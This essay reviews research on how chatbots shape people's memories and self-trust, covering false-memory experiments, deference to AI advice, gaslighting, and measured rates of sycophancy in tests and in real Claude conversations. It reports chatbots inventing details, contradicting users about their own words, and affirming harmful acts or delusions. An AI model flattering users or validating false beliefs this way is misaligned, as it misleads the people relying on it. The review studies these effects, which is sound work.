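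Every group saw the second set of images labeled as enhanced. The label did not prevent the false memories, but the experiment can't show whether it reduced them, because no group saw the images without it. Some participants may also have remembered both versions and mixed up which came first. The difference between this confusion and a false memory may not matter much in ordinary life, because the edited version is often the one people keep and look at again.

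The MIT Media Lab, where the research took place, describes the three experiments as evidence of an "unprecedented capacity to shape and distort human memory". The experiments do not show that this capacity is unprecedented, because none of them compared an AI system with a person doing the same thing. Chan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a robot that gave people incorrect information influenced their memories about as much as a human did. They also cite evidence that interviewers who confirm wrong answers increase false memories.

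### When nobody tells the chatbot to mislead

In all three experiments, the researchers supplied the falsehoods or asked for them. Chan and colleagues wrote the false details into the questions and instructed GPT-4 to treat an answer as consistent with the evidence if it accepted those details. The results are therefore evidence of how people respond to a misleading chatbot, but they can't show how often an ordinary chatbot misleads anyone.

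Zhou, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to ordinary use in *Tell Me What I Missed*. They showed 28 people a confusing 36-second video of a convenience store robbery and, 15 minutes later, had them write a witness statement with GPT-4's help. The chatbot had no special instructions for 13 people, but for the other 15 it followed a standard guide to interviewing witnesses, so it would ask what colour a car was but not whether the car was red.

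The chatbot that had not been instructed to mislead still invented details. Participants noticed when it mentioned a fire, or sounds in a silent video. They were less sure about additions that fitted the scene, such as the number of people or the colour of their clothes, and usually blamed their own memories for the uncertainty. One participant suspected that the chatbot had added details but said, "I just didn't know how to correct it".

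An hour after writing their statements, both groups answered about 24 of 50 factual questions correctly. This doesn't show that the invented details were harmless, because everyone had used a chatbot and the researchers did not test anyone's memory beforehand. In a pilot, they had found that people's memories kept changing even without a chatbot, so a drop in scores from an earlier test would have been hard to interpret without a comparison group.

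There are hints of other effects, but the groups were tiny and the researchers tested many relationships, so some of these results could easily be chance. In the guided group, people who thought they had understood the event clearly tended to remember more of it (a correlation of 0.55). In the other group, this sense of clarity was unrelated to accuracy, but people who had it tended to rate the chatbot as more accurate (0.66). People in that group also judged the intruder more harshly.

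Chatbots can also help memory. *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory* (Dando and Adam, 2025) reports an experiment in which mock witnesses who gave a brief first account to a chatbot had better recall in a later interview with a person. Recalling something soon after it happens can strengthen the memory, and a chatbot may be available when no trained interviewer is. The danger seems to come from what a chatbot adds to an account, and a chatbot that mostly asks neutral questions adds little.

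### Memories of one's own life

People's memories of their own past may be harder to distort than their memories of a shop robbery they watched on video in an experiment. The robbery means little to them, while they know their own past better and have other memories to check it against.

The best-known evidence on personal memories comes from a 1995 experiment in which Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell tried to convince adults that they had been lost in a shopping mall as children. About 25% of participants later reported some memory of it, and a 2023 replication put the figure at 35%. However, Neuroscience News' *False Memories Are Harder to Create Than Once Thought* reports that other researchers reanalysed the replication and found that none of the participants had formed a fully false memory of the invented event. Many had described real experiences or expressed serious doubt about the invented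 details.

*People Likely Aren't as Susceptible to False Memories as Researchers Thought*, a Scientific American article by the researchers who did the reanalysis, distinguishes implanting a memory of an entire event from changing someone's memory of visual details, which Loftus had already shown to be possible. This distinction suggests that a chatbot is unlikely to make Dana remember a lunch that never took place. It is more likely to change her memory of who shouted first, a small detail of a fast and upsetting quarrel.

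Chatbots that store notes on past conversations could be more likely to change what users remember, because they can present an error as something the user once told them. *Can an LLM dream?* (2026) describes an experiment that corrupted some of an AI agent's text notes about users' lives. In one run, 40% of the text was random, and the agent wrote 112 notes marking material as corrupted and kept no passages from *Moby-Dick*. But when a rewriting step introduced plausible wrong details, the agent treated them as fact and used them in its answers. The paper compares this to the misinformation effect in people.

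Zhou and colleagues' participants similarly caught absurd additions but were unsure about plausible ones. A user and a chatbot that check a story together may therefore miss the same errors. However, this experiment used deliberately corrupted notes, so it can't show how often the memory features in commercial chatbots go wrong.

*Remember You* (2026) examines how people use "deadbots", chatbots that imitate someone who has died, to reconstruct memories of that person. It describes a hybrid kind of memory that combines the user's own recollections with material generated by an algorithm. If a daughter asks a deadbot of her parent about a childhood holiday, it may invent a detail, and she can no longer check it with her parent, the person best placed to correct it.

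### Hallucinating with a chatbot

The philosopher Lucy Osler (2025), in *Hallucinating with AI*, argues that people who rely on chatbots to remember and make sense of their lives can come to hallucinate with them. By "hallucinate" she means having false perceptions or developing false beliefs, memories or stories about oneself. She thinks a person and a chatbot can build a false memory together, and that the usual account misses this because it describes only a chatbot producing a false statement and a person accepting it. The paper appeared in *Philosophy & Technology* in 2026.

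Osler starts from distributed cognition, the view that a person's thinking can take place partly in the tools and people around them. Its most famous example is Otto, an imaginary man with Alzheimer's disease who finds his way to a museum by consulting a notebook he always carries. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that the notebook is part of Otto's memory because it does the job that other people's brains do. Osler treats this as a matter of degree, so that the more Otto uses a tool, trusts it and fits it to his own life, the more of his remembering takes place through it.

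Osler then replaces Otto's notebook with a chatbot that stores his conversations. When he asks about his favourite places in New York, it lists the real ones but adds a "Yankee Museum for Contemporary Art", which does not exist. If it also generates a picture of him there, he may begin to remember visiting it. On her view, the error is now part of how Otto remembers, so the hallucination belongs to Otto and the chatbot together.

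A chatbot can also contribute to a false memory without inventing anything. If a user describes themselves as the wronged partner in a break-up or the reasonable one in a family argument, the chatbot may accept this account and build on it. In one of Osler's examples, someone asks Claude how to recover an inheritance they say their mother has hidden in a Swiss vault, and Claude offers advice without questioning whether the inheritance exists.

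Osler acknowledges that people also confirm one another's false memories. A couple recalling a holiday may correct each other's mistakes, or may both become surer of the same mistake. But a spouse who was on the holiday has an independent memory of it, whereas a chatbot usually has only the user's account and cannot look up what happened at an event like Dana's lunch. For this reason, Osler doubts that better fact-checking and less sycophancy will solve the problem.

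One could object that Otto's mistake is an ordinary false belief from an unreliable source, and that calling it a shared hallucination adds nothing. No experiment could settle whether part of Otto's memory is in the chatbot. Osler says much of her warning holds even for readers who reject distributed cognition, and this seems right, since a false memory can do the same damage wherever one locates it. Her claim that regular reliance on a chatbot changes how people remember their lives is easier to test, but the experiments with robberies, articles and photographs don't test it, because their participants had one short session and no personal connection to the material.

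Stored conversations could also make people's memories more accurate. If Dana wrote to the chatbot on the evening of the lunch, her messages are probably a better record than what she remembers a month later. A chatbot that quoted them accurately could correct her memory, as rereading a diary could, although it would also preserve any mistakes in what she wrote.

A good test of Osler's claim would use real events that researchers could check, for example against recordings or accounts that several people wrote separately on the same day. Over several weeks, participants would discuss these events with an ordinary chatbot that stores past conversations, keep a diary, or do neither. The researchers would not instruct the chatbot to mislead, but they would record its errors. Participants would later recall the events without help and earn money for accurate answers, to discourage them from repeating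 things they did not remember.

If Osler is right, the chatbot's errors should appear in these recollections, most often among the people who relied on it most. Some people should also remember sights or sounds that fit the errors but that the chatbot never mentioned. Another group could read the same errors in written notes, to separate the effect of conversation from that of an inaccurate record. If the notes distorted memory just as much, the chatbot's role as a companion in remembering would matter less than Osler thinks.

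## Can a chatbot make people trust their own reasoning too little?

People are often right to defer to a chatbot that disagrees with them, because chatbots answer many questions about tax, medicine or grammar more accurately than most people can. Whether someone trusts their own reasoning too little therefore depends on how reliable the chatbot is on the question they disagree about.

### When to give way

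Suppose a user is 70% sure that the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes, and an adviser who worked it out independently says no. By Bayes' rule, the user's new probability for yes depends on how often the adviser is right about questions of this kind:

Right 90% of the time: (0.7 × 0.1) ÷ (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9) ≈ 0.21

Right 60% of the time: (0.7 × 0.4) ÷ (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6) ≈ 0.61

Right 50% of the time: (0.7 × 0.5) ÷ (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.70

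With the 90% adviser, the user should switch to no and be 79% sure of it. With the 60% adviser, the user should stick with yes but be a little less sure. A chatbot that contradicts someone's private memory has no access to what happened, so it does no better than a coin toss and its disagreement should change nothing. In general, the user should switch only if the adviser's reliability is higher than the user's own confidence, which here is 70%.

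People are harmed when they defer to an adviser more than its reliability warrants. Someone whose confidence falls from 70% to 21% because the 60% adviser disagreed has lost more confidence than they should have, even if the adviser happens to be right this time.

In practice, people rarely know how accurate a chatbot is on the question they are asking. The same chatbot may be right 95% of the time about capital cities and know nothing about who shouted first at a family lunch, yet sound equally sure about both. Its opinion also has to be independent of the user's. If the user's first idea came from another chatbot trained on much of the same text, the two chatbots will tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

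### Giving up "I don't know"

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) describe five experiments with 3,132 people on whether people decline to answer when they don't know. Participants received six hard questions about details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could decline to answer any of them. Some had access to answers from an AI model. The researchers picked details that online text rarely mentions, so the model's answers were nearly always wrong.

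In the first experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6%. The model had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with stored wrong answers. This time, people without the AI declined 44% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 3%.

The other three experiments added financial incentives for half of the participants, who gained ten cents for each correct answer, lost ten cents for each wrong one, and lost nothing for declining.

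| Experiment | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI on request, payment explained once: unpaid | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| The same: paid | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| AI on request, payment reminder at every question: unpaid | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| The same: paid | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| AI answer shown automatically: unpaid | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
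| The same: paid | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

The remaining responses were all wrong answers. In the experiment with reminders, wrong answers made up about 40% of unpaid participants' responses without the AI and 87% with it. Only the experiment that explained the payment once also asked people how confident they were. Its unpaid participants' confidence averaged 30 out of 100 without the AI and 76 with it.

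Paying people for accuracy restored only a little of their caution. They consulted the AI less often and got more answers right, but the share of questions they declined to answer rose at most from 2% to 8%. Under the payment rule, declining lost them no money, and answering made sense only if they were more than 50% sure. In the experiment with reminders, the average paid participant would have lost about 36 cents over the six questions with the AI, compared with about three cents without it.

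The drop in correct answers is stronger evidence about self-trust than the drop in "I don't know" responses. If people had used the AI only for questions they couldn't answer themselves, they would have got about as many right as the people without it, but they got only about a third as many. Marcoccia and colleagues infer that people gave up answers they knew or could have worked out. But participants did not write down an answer before consulting the AI, so some may have rejected an answer they remembered, while others may never have tried to remember one.

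This is an unusual degree of deference. Marcoccia and colleagues note that in experiments on advice from other people, participants typically move only about a third of the way towards the adviser's view.

The participants may have been sensibly delegating to a tool they expected to be reliable. The researchers reject this explanation because the advice was wrong, but the participants did not know that. When the researchers tried some leading models on the same questions, all of them failed on the hardest one but often got the others right. Someone who has no idea about the turtle, and who reasonably expects the AI to be right 75% of the time, should give its answer and be about 75% sure. The participants with AI access reported almost exactly that level of confidence. They may have overestimated the AI's reliability on obscure visual details rather than given too much weight to that estimate.

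Marcoccia and colleagues also cite work by Shaw and Nave in which people's behavior is harder to excuse. Shaw and Nave secretly varied how accurate an AI was, and people who consulted it when it was wrong became less accurate but more confident, even after errors. A person who learned from those errors would have judged the AI less reliable.

### When an AI contradicts a first guess

In *What's the Difference?*, Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026) asked people for an answer before they heard the AI's, which shows more directly what happens when the two answers conflict. Each of 81 people read eight invented descriptions of a patient's symptoms. For each one, they chose among three diagnoses and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then heard a recorded AI recommendation, chose again and rated their confidence again. The researchers had arranged for the recommendation to agree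 with the person's first choice in four cases and disagree in the other four.

| Recommendation | Cases | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the participant | 324 | +0.96 |
| Disagreed | 324 | −0.09 |
| Disagreed, and the participant kept their diagnosis | 176 | −0.36 |
| Disagreed, and the participant switched | 148 | +0.24 |

People changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of the cases where the AI disagreed and in 1.2% of those where it agreed. When the AI disagreed, people who kept their diagnosis became less sure of it, while those who switched were slightly surer of the new diagnosis than they had been of the old one. Because these changes went in opposite directions, average confidence hardly changed.

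Röthlingshöfer and colleagues interpret the difference between +0.96 and −0.09 as evidence of confirmation bias, the tendency to give more weight to information that fits one's existing beliefs. They argue that an even-handed person would lose about as much confidence after disagreement as they gain after agreement. That need not be true when people can change their answer. Suppose everyone begins 70% sure of their answer to a yes-or-no question, and half of them think the AI is right 90% of the time while the other half think 60%. If the AI agrees, the first half should rise to 95% and the second half to 78%, an average gain of 17 points. If it disagrees, the first half should switch and be 79% sure of the new answer, a gain of nine points. The second half should keep their answer and be 61% sure, a loss of nine points, so the average change after disagreement is about zero even though nobody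 is biased.

The difference remained when the researchers compared only people who kept their diagnosis. But people who keep their answer after the AI disagrees probably give it little weight, so we wouldn't expect them to lose much confidence. This calculation shows only that the results could have occurred without a bias. It can't show that participants were unbiased, because the experiment had three options and used a rating scale instead of probabilities.

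The experiment is better evidence of how easily an AI can raise people's confidence without good reason. The AI's recommendations followed a schedule and carried no information about the right diagnosis, but people's confidence still rose by about 0.4 points, averaged across cases where the AI agreed and disagreed with them.

The study can't show whether people deferred to the AI too much, because the researchers did not score any diagnosis as correct. They had no medical training but wrote the cases themselves, and they recruited most participants through their own acquaintances. People may also respond differently to their own chest pain than to an invented patient's. Participants seemed to think harder when contradicted, taking an average of 6.0 seconds to decide instead of 2.7. Giving the AI a warm, human-sounding voice rather than a flat, mechanical one made no detectable difference.

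### How an AI's confidence affects the user's

An AI can affect how sure people are of answers they work out alone. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) had 270 people predict whether individuals earned more than $50,000 a year, given details such as age and occupation. Participants made the first 40 predictions alone. For the next 40, they gave their own prediction and confidence, then saw an AI's. They made the last 40 alone again. The AI was a simple statistical classifier, not a chatbot, and it displayed its confidence as a percentage. Its confidence averaged 80% and it was right 80% of the time, while participants on their own were right 64% of the time.

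During the middle stage, people's confidence in their own predictions moved towards the AI's average confidence. In the last stage, without the AI, their confidence was still closer to the AI's than it had been at the start. Telling people immediately whether each prediction was right reduced this shift, and for those people the difference between the first and last stages was not statistically significant.

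Most participants' confidence drifted upwards. In the middle stage, 201 of the 270 were less confident than the AI but already more confident than their accuracy justified, so moving towards the AI's confidence level made their calibration worse. In the first stage, more accurate people were slightly more confident (a correlation of 0.17). This correlation was too weak to detect in the later stages, so a person's confidence had become a poorer guide to their accuracy.

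Every participant saw the AI in the middle stage, so part of the rise could come from practice. Li and colleagues reply that some people whose confidence started above the AI's became less confident. That is only weak evidence that the AI affected them, because unusually high scores tend to fall on a second measurement.

In the groups where the AI acted as an adviser, participants kept their own predictions somewhat more often than they should have, on average. About 31% of their first predictions conflicted with the AI's, and they switched in roughly 60% of those cases. The AI was probably right in about three-quarters of them. There were only two possible answers, so exactly one side was right in each conflict, and the AI was right 16 percentage points more often overall than participants' first predictions. That gap requires the AI to have been right in about 23 or 24 of the 31 points.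 Overconfidence would explain why participants didn't switch more often, and people with poorer calibration did reject correct advice more often.

In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) conclude that chatbot advice can raise people's confidence in themselves. In their second experiment, 300 people planned four events, such as a camping trip, and the researchers gave about half of them, chosen at random, a plan written by ChatGPT for two of the events. Participants rated their confidence in their own planning before and after each event.

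The evidence that the advice boosted self-confidence is thin. After adjusting for people's initial confidence, average self-confidence after the task was the same with and without advice (p = 0.999). The conclusion depends on a barely significant interaction (p = 0.042), in which initial confidence predicted later confidence less strongly among people who had seen the advice. The fitted figures imply that the advice raised confidence among people who began unsure and lowered it among those who began confident. When everyone later planned an event without help, those who had received advice were no more or less confident than the others.

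The advice also seems to have narrowed what people thought about. The researchers secretly removed three important steps from ChatGPT's plans. People who saw these plans wrote more complete plans overall than people who worked alone, but they included fewer of the missing steps (18% versus 25%).

People sometimes resist a confident AI. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) tested how people respond when an AI judges whether someone is lying. When a low-accuracy model made an accusation, participants moved further from its judgment the more confident it was. Perhaps they were reluctant to call someone a liar because an AI said so. Deference to an AI in a film quiz may therefore not predict how people respond when it accuses someone.

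### Can a chatbot gaslight someone?

The contradictions described so far concerned films, patients and strangers' incomes. A chatbot can also contradict people about their own experience. Dana's chatbot, for example, insisted that she had told it her brother shouted first. People often call this gaslighting, after a 1938 play that became a film in 1944. In the film, Paula's husband secretly searches the attic for jewels, which makes the gas lamps in the rest of the house dim. When she notices, he tells her she is imagining it.

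Spear (2019), in *Epistemic dimensions of gaslighting*, describes the husband as attacking Paula's self-trust. Spear argues that it is rational to trust oneself without a special argument for it. People can check their own faculties only by using them, so nobody can prove from scratch that their faculties are reliable. But good evidence can defeat self-trust, such as a close friend pointing out that someone has been misremembering things a lot lately.

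Spear also uses a distinction between two kinds of evidence against a belief. The first is evidence that the belief is false, as when a historian tells someone who thinks the French Revolution began in 1778 that it began in 1789. The second undermines the reason for holding the belief, as when someone learns that the website where they read the 1778 date is full of errors. Gaslighting uses the second kind against a person's own mind. If Paula accepts that her memory is failing, she has reason to doubt everything she remembers, including anything that might have shown her that her husband was lying.

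Philosophers disagree about whether gaslighting requires intent. Kate Abramson, whose definition Manne quotes, describes it as emotional manipulation in which the gaslighter tries, consciously or not, to make someone feel that her reactions and memories are not merely mistaken but groundless. Spear thinks Abramson neglects the role of evidence and trust, but agrees that the gaslighter must aim to destroy the victim's standing to disagree. In *Gaslighting, Misogyny, and Psychological Oppression*, Stark describes manipulative gaslighting, which also involves intent. On these views, a chatbot that hallucinates isn't gaslighting anyone, although a person could use a chatbot to gaslight someone.

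Kirk-Giannini, in *Dilemmatic Gaslighting*, argues that gaslighting doesn't require an intent to manipulate. If a woman reports sexual harassment and her colleagues dismiss her account, he thinks they can gaslight her by putting her in a dilemma. She must either believe them and conclude that something is badly wrong with how she forms beliefs, or disbelieve them and damage her relationship with them.

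Kirk-Giannini's definition of gaslighting in *Gaslighting and Epistemic Competence* (2025) has four conditions. The speaker intentionally communicates a claim. The listener knows, and the speaker could know, that if the claim is true, the listener has good reason to doubt her competence in some area. The speaker does not know that the claim is true or that the listener lacks that competence. The listener gives the speaker's word significant weight. The paper drops an earlier requirement that the competence be a basic one, such as sight or memory. The philosopher Scott Hill had objected to that requirement because men could gaslight a woman by telling her that women are incapable of advanced statistics.

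This definition still excludes ordinary disagreement. Even a very good mathematician makes slips in long calculations, so being told about one is no reason to doubt one's ability. But telling someone that the large yellow vase in front of them is blue gives them reason to doubt their eyesight, because people with working eyesight don't make that mistake in good light. A chatbot that wrongly corrects a user's tax calculation has made an error, but it doesn't meet the definition.

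Dana's case is harder to classify. The chatbot's claim was false and she took it seriously, but it is unclear whether a language model intentionally communicates anything, and people often forget a line they typed earlier. Her dilemma is also weaker than Paula's because she can close the chat without giving up a marriage, although someone who relies on a chatbot for company might have more to lose.

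Like gaslighting, a chatbot's confident denial pressures a person to trust their own memory less than a source that has earned their trust on other subjects. Dana can protect herself by separating the chatbot's claim about the lunch from its claim about their conversation. It had no access to the lunch, so its view of who shouted first should not change her mind. It did have access to the conversation, so she has some reason to believe it about what she typed, but she can scroll up and check.

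Robin Stern, a psychoanalyst who writes about gaslighting, says it involves control, manipulation and a power dynamic. She thinks a two-hour conversation between a man named Kevin and a chatbot called Sydney contained gaslighting behaviour but did not amount to an abusive gaslighting relationship. That distinction seems sensible for most such cases, since a single false denial can unsettle someone without affecting them as much as months of denials from a husband would.

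There are also anecdotes of chatbots making people doubt memories that were probably correct. In *I'm an AI expert, so how did I get gaslit by ChatGPT?*, Liu describes drafting an email to follow up on a conversation that he and his wife had with their son's teacher. He asked ChatGPT only to correct the language, but it told him that he was highlighting the wrong details and rewrote the email. Liu put off sending it for days. His wife said the new version did not reflect the conversation at all, but after reading the exchange with ChatGPT she began to doubt her memory too. They spent two more days wondering whether they had misremembered before Liu sent his original draft with a few grammatical corrections.

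This is one man's account, and he regularly writes about the dangers of AI. He says ChatGPT criticised his choice of details, but he doesn't describe it denying that the conversation took place. The couple's doubt about their memory was their own. The story shows that even a knowledgeable person can lose confidence this way, but not how often it happens. A better-documented example is the participant in the robbery experiment whom the chatbot talked out of doubting the tattoo, though the researchers had set up that chatbot to mislead.

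### Lower self-trust or borrowed confidence?

The most direct evidence of falling self-confidence comes from *Authorship Drift* (2026), in which 302 people wrote with a language model's help. Their belief in their own ability fell by an average of 0.115 points per turn on a seven-point scale, while their trust in the model rose by 0.111. However, confidence stayed about level for 57% of participants, and another 11% followed a pattern that the researchers classed as recovery. People who trusted the model more lost less confidence in themselves, which is the opposite of what we would expect if trust in the model replaced trust in oneself.

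*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports a smaller decline. Participants who saw one display of a language model's uncertainty rated their self-confidence at 4.09, compared with 4.28 for those who saw no such display. The analysis was exploratory, and every group still trusted itself more than the model. If people had been overconfident, a small fall would have made their confidence more accurate.

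On current evidence, chatbots are more likely to make people too sure of the answers they supply than to make people doubt themselves in general. No reported fall in self-confidence is nearly as large as the rise from 30 to 76 in the film quiz. That rise came from access to an answer, without the flattery that makes people overconfident in other experiments.

But a person can be confident in an answer because they have stopped relying on themselves. Marcoccia and colleagues asked people, "How confident are you about your answer?" Someone who had copied the AI's answer could reply "very" while doubting their own knowledge of films. Experiments could separate trust in oneself from trust in the AI by asking people, before they choose, how likely their own first answer is to be right and how likely the AI's is.

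The larger gap is the lack of long-term studies of self-trust. Li and colleagues found that the AI still affected people's confidence after it was gone, but they studied this only within one session of about half an hour. *Tailored to you* (2026) followed people over several sessions, and they came to see the chatbot as more competent and felt closer to it. Regular users might therefore defer to chatbots more readily over time, though a person can think more highly of a chatbot without thinking less of themselves. To find out, researchers would need to assign people to use a chatbot or go without one for months, then test how accurately they judge their own answers and how easily they abandon correct ones.

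## How often does this happen in ordinary use?

Experiments show what a flattering or misleading chatbot can do to people, but not how often people encounter one, because the researchers usually decided how the chatbot would behave. Three easily confused rates are relevant to that question. Tests of models measure how often a chatbot sides with its user. Ratings of real conversations estimate how often a chat could leave someone with a false belief. The third rate is how often transcripts contain signs that this happened, such as a user reporting that they acted on the belief. In some tests, chatbots side with the user at least half the time, while the best estimates for severe distortion in real conversations are below one in a thousand.

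### How often models take the user's side

Alongside their experiments on quarrels, Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models, four from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and seven that anyone can download, from Meta, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral. They gave the models 3,027 requests for advice, 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, and 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a piece of work. A language model judged whether each reply affirmed what the user had done or planned to do.

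The paper reports that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, which seems to mean 49 percentage points. On the requests for advice, humans affirmed the action 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48% higher. The models also sided with 51% of the Reddit writers and endorsed 47% of the harmful acts. The average of 48, 51 and 47 is about 49, and a relative increase could not be calculated for the Reddit posts because the human rate there was zero. If this reading is right, the models affirmed about 87% of the actions in the requests for advice, rather than the 58% that a relative increase would give.

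The comparison with humans is less fair for the Reddit posts, where the human rate is zero because Cheng and colleagues chose posts where the forum's verdict went against the writer. Individual voters would sometimes have sided with the writer, so someone who asks one friend would also sometimes hear that they did nothing wrong.

For the other two sets, the rates leave out replies that neither affirmed nor rejected the action. The median model had 885 counted replies to the requests for advice and 1,432 to the harmful acts. If the remaining replies took no side, a typical model explicitly endorsed a harmful act in about one in ten of all its replies, compared with one in two of the counted replies. That is still a lot of endorsements of forgery and lying, but a user would be less likely to see one than the rate for counted replies suggests.

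### Newer models

These results appeared in *Science* in March 2026, after OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o, one of the 11 models, as ChatGPT's default. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) examined how quickly such results go out of date by repeating 50 widely cited tests on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. It counts a finding as expired if the trend across models leaves no more than a fifth of the original effect.

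Six of the 11 findings about sycophancy and deception had expired, including the finding that models abandon correct answers when a user challenges them. Newer models therefore seem better at sticking to correct answers. But models' tendency to praise whatever the user has said they like had grown stronger. An expired finding can still hold for particular models, because expiry depends on the overall trend.

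Some evidence goes against the good news about facts. BusinessGreen's *'Sycophantic by design'* (2026) reports a study by UNESCO and University College London in which users could quickly talk popular models out of established climate science. That study appeared two weeks after Queen and Zou's. It may have used weaker models or more persistent users, or models may give way more easily on climate.

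The most detailed recent test of social sycophancy is *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026). It compares two ways of reaching ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Most people use a company's website or app, while researchers usually use the application programming interface (API), which lets software send prompts to the model directly. The website may add the company's own instructions, safety features and memory of the user, so the same question can get a different answer.

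Klem and Peters sent each model 1,000 Reddit posts in which the forum had blamed the writer, and checked whether the replies validated the writer, softened the criticism or accepted the writer's framing. They also described 1,000 quarrels to each model twice, once from each side, and asked for a one-word verdict. They counted a model as morally sycophantic if it cleared both people. If Dana and her brother each asked about the lunch, such a model would tell each of them they had done nothing wrong.

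Overall, the websites were more sycophantic than the APIs. The largest difference was an odds ratio of 7.56. At that ratio, a model that softened its criticism in 20% of replies through the API would do so in about 65% on the website. DeepSeek was a large exception, clearing both people in 82.3% of quarrels through the API and 43% on its website. Some of those verdicts may have been fair, since in some quarrels neither person did much wrong.

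A review that Klem and Peters cite found that 96% of 113 studies of sycophancy had mainly used APIs, so published rates may be too low or too high for ordinary users. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared the API with ChatGPT's interface in simulated 20-turn conversations. According to Klem and Peters, GPT-4o's average sycophancy score was higher through the API (1.98 versus 1.66), while GPT-5's was about the same either way (0.77 and 0.78). GPT-5 was much less sycophantic than GPT-4o, but the study still found substantial levels of bad behaviour in it. When the researchers retested the same API two months later, the pattern of behaviour had completely reversed, so even careful measurements may soon be out of date.

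Most tests also start from an empty chat, whereas a regular user's chatbot may have stored a good deal of information about them. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) used two weeks of real chat history from 38 people. Giving Gemini 2.5 Pro a stored profile of the user raised its rate of excessive agreement by 45%. Llama 4 Scout became 15% more agreeable even with synthetic history that did not come from the user, so some of the effect in that model may come from the longer prompt rather than from information about the user.

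Conlon and Schwardmann found no sign that leading models are becoming more sycophantic over time. The tests don't give one current rate, because sycophancy varies with the model, the kind of sycophancy measured, the month, and whether the model is used through a website or an API, so a user can't tell from a published average how often their own chatbot flatters them.

### Rating 1.5 million conversations with Claude

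Since sycophancy alone does not show harm, it helps to look at real conversations, as Sharma, McCain and colleagues did. They worked in four steps:

1. They took a random sample of 1,499,397 conversations from Claude's consumer website between 12 and 19 December 2025.
2. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, removed conversations that had little to do with the question, such as purely technical work, and those in which the user had malicious aims. This left 110,233 conversations, or about 7% of the sample.
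3. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated each remaining conversation's reality distortion potential (the risk of false beliefs) from none to severe.
4. Where a conversation scored moderate or severe on any of the study's three kinds of distortion, the larger model also looked for signs that a distortion had occurred.

To protect users' privacy, models did this work without a person reading the raw conversations. The rating guide gave invented examples of each level:

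| Level | What the chatbot does | Example from the guide |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | Agrees too readily or leaves a small error alone | Says there has been "a lot of debate" about whether 5G masts weaken the immune system |
| Moderate | Validates a doubtful belief or leaves a serious misunderstanding uncorrected | Repeatedly supports a cancer patient who is replacing chemotherapy with coffee enemas |
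| Severe | Confirms a delusion or supplies invented information | Tells someone that their dead mother really is sending them messages |

Claude Opus 4.5 rated 0.076% of the 1.5 million conversations as severe, or about 1,140. It found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048%, or about 720. Those users wrote things such as "you've opened my eyes", or described acting on the belief, such as by ending relationships or confronting supposed conspirators. Most still held the belief when the conversation ended.

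Sharma and colleagues apply these rates to a hypothetical chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, a volume they consider conservative given how many people use ChatGPT. About 76,000 conversations a day would have severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, and about 48,000 would contain visible signs of distortion. The number of people involved may be lower, because someone with a fixed false belief may start several conversations about it in a day. The calculation assumes that the chatbot and its users behave like Claude and its users.

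The search for visible signs of distortion covered moderate conversations as well as severe ones, and moderate ones are more common. Dividing 48,000 by 76,000 therefore doesn't show that most severe conversations mislead the user. Sharma and colleagues analysed 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe reality distortion potential. If those were all such conversations in the sample, they made up about one conversation in 200, and about a tenth as many conversations showed visible distortion.

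The levels mostly describe how far the chatbot's replies depart from reality, not what could happen to the user, so the severe rate is not a count of the most dangerous conversations. As the cancer example shows, a patient who gives up chemotherapy could die after a conversation rated moderate, while someone who takes comfort in messages from their mother might come to no harm after one rated severe.

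### What the risky conversations have in common

The most common way Claude could have distorted a user's beliefs was unwarranted validation, followed by false precision, or giving specific answers about things nobody could know. Claude rarely invented things outright, which fits the experiments in which a slanted selection of true examples misled people.

The false or doubtful beliefs were most often about what another person was thinking or feeling. A chatbot that has heard only one side of a relationship can't judge this well, and the user usually can't check its answer. In most of the groups of similar conversations, the distortion grew as the chat went on. Users asked for confirmation, got it, and built on it, much as the simulated user did in Chandra and colleagues' model. They seldom checked the beliefs in any other way.

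Conversations about relationships and lifestyle had the highest rate of risk, at about 8%. The rate was about 5% for health and for society and culture. Software development made up about 40% of all use and had a rate below 1%. The 8% figure is not comparable with 0.076%, because it includes moderate ratings as well as severe ones and covers two risks besides false beliefs: letting the chatbot make moral judgments, and letting it make decisions or write personal messages. Someone who asks Claude to write every text to a new boyfriend could count towards the 8% without believing anything false.

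The rate also seems to have risen. Anthropic deletes ordinary conversations after a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion rose over the year, sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. Visible distortion also rose that summer but had fallen again by the end of the period.

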